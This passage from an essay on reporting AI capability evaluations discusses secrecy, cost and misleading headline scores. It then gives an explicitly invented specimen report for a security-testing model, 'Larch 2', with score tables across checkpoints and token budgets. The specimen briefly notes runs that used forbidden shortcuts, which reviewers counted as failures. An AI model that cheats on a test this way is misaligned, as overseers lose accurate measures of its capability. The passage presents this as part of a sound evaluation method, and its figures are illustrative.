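
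Commercial secrecy is a harder problem. A developer may have spent months building a harness that gets more out of its model, and a full description could help competitors. An independent body can inspect the harness and confirm that the elicitation was sound, but outsiders have to trust its judgement and can't run a competing model under the same conditions. ISED therefore wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. A developer that keeps the code secret can still publish the token limit and number of attempts, since these usually reveal little about how the harness works.

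Fuller reports also take time and money. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their criteria and found that many needed only a few sentences. Extra runs are more expensive, but STREAM gives full credit to a developer that explains why it didn't test alternative conditions. Reuel and colleagues argue that people have seldom adopted forms they must fill in by hand, so their website extracts what it can automatically. This saves work only if the original report contains the information. ISED suggests that disclosure should be proportionate to a system's risk and impact, which is sensible because a minor update to a low-risk model doesn't need the same report as a model close to a dangerous threshold.

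More numbers can also mislead readers, as happened when people compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with an older model's score from a different harness. Reuel and colleagues interviewed policy specialists, who wanted clear conclusions and had little time for technical detail, so the website has a plain-language summary as well as a research view with the settings. A summary alone doesn't prevent a company from promoting its most flattering number. To prevent that, the developer has to name its main result before testing and keep it at the top of the report, whatever the other scores are.

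### A specimen report

The model Larch 2 and all the numbers in its report are invented. Its developer plans to sell it to companies that test their own software for security weaknesses. The test has 200 private tasks, and in each one the model must find a weakness and prove that it exists. The developer's safety policy sets a threshold of 60% on single attempts.

The developer saved checkpoints A, B and C during reinforcement learning and made two versions of each, one helpful-only and one with safety training. Checkpoint C with safety training is the release candidate. Each run ends when the model submits an answer or has used 25 million tokens. The developer calculates the scores for all three budgets from the same runs, so the 18 scores take 1,200 runs instead of 3,600. At $10 a run, the average AISI reported for attempts of up to 50 million tokens, the 1,200 runs would cost about $12,000.

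| Version (invented data) | 1 million tokens | 5 million tokens | 25 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, helpful-only | 24.0% | 33.5% | 39.0% |
| A, safety-trained | 21.0% | 30.0% | 35.5% |
| B, helpful-only | 28.5% | 40.0% | 47.5% |
| B, safety-trained | 25.0% | 35.5% | 42.0% |
| C, helpful-only | 29.0% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| C, safety-trained (release candidate) | 27.0% | 37.0% | 43.0% |

The highest score, 47.5%, has a 95% interval from 41% to 54%. Choosing the best of 18 scores probably inflated it, so the developer repeats the combination that produced it on 100 new tasks. The upper end of the original interval doesn't need correcting for this selection, because the truly best combination, whichever it is, scored at most 47.5%, and its own interval therefore ends at or below 54%.

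That limit applies only to budgets of up to 25 million tokens. In the highest-scoring combination, 31 of the 200 runs used their whole token budget without producing an answer. If all 31 had succeeded with more tokens, the score would have been 63%, above the threshold. The rule-out claim therefore has to include the budget.

| Item | Larch 2 report (all numbers invented) |
|---|---|
| Planned primary result | 37.0% (95% interval 31% to 44%) for the release candidate at 5 million tokens, the limit in the standard product |
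| Highest result | 47.5% (41% to 54%) for checkpoint B, helpful-only, at 25 million tokens |
| Repeat of the highest result | 45% (36% to 55%) on 100 new tasks |
| Combinations tried | 18: three checkpoints, two fine-tuning stages and three token budgets |
| Earlier tuning | Four prompts on 40 other tasks; the developer kept one and used it for every version |
| Attempts | One per task, with no feedback on whether the answer was right |
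| What the intervals cover | Luck in the choice of tasks and in single runs, but not under-elicitation |
| Refusals | The release candidate refused 7 of 200 tasks; these count as failures, and leaving them out raises the primary result to 38.3% |
| Checks for cheating | Reviewers read every successful run and counted two forbidden shortcuts as failures |
| Details withheld | The tasks and the harness code; a government institute examined both and published a statement |
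| Product claim | The released Larch 2 finds and proves about 37% of weaknesses like those in the test in a single attempt of up to 5 million tokens. |
| Rule-out claim | With this harness, none of the six versions reaches 60% in a single attempt of up to 25 million tokens, but the test does not rule this out for larger budgets, repeated attempts or better harnesses. |
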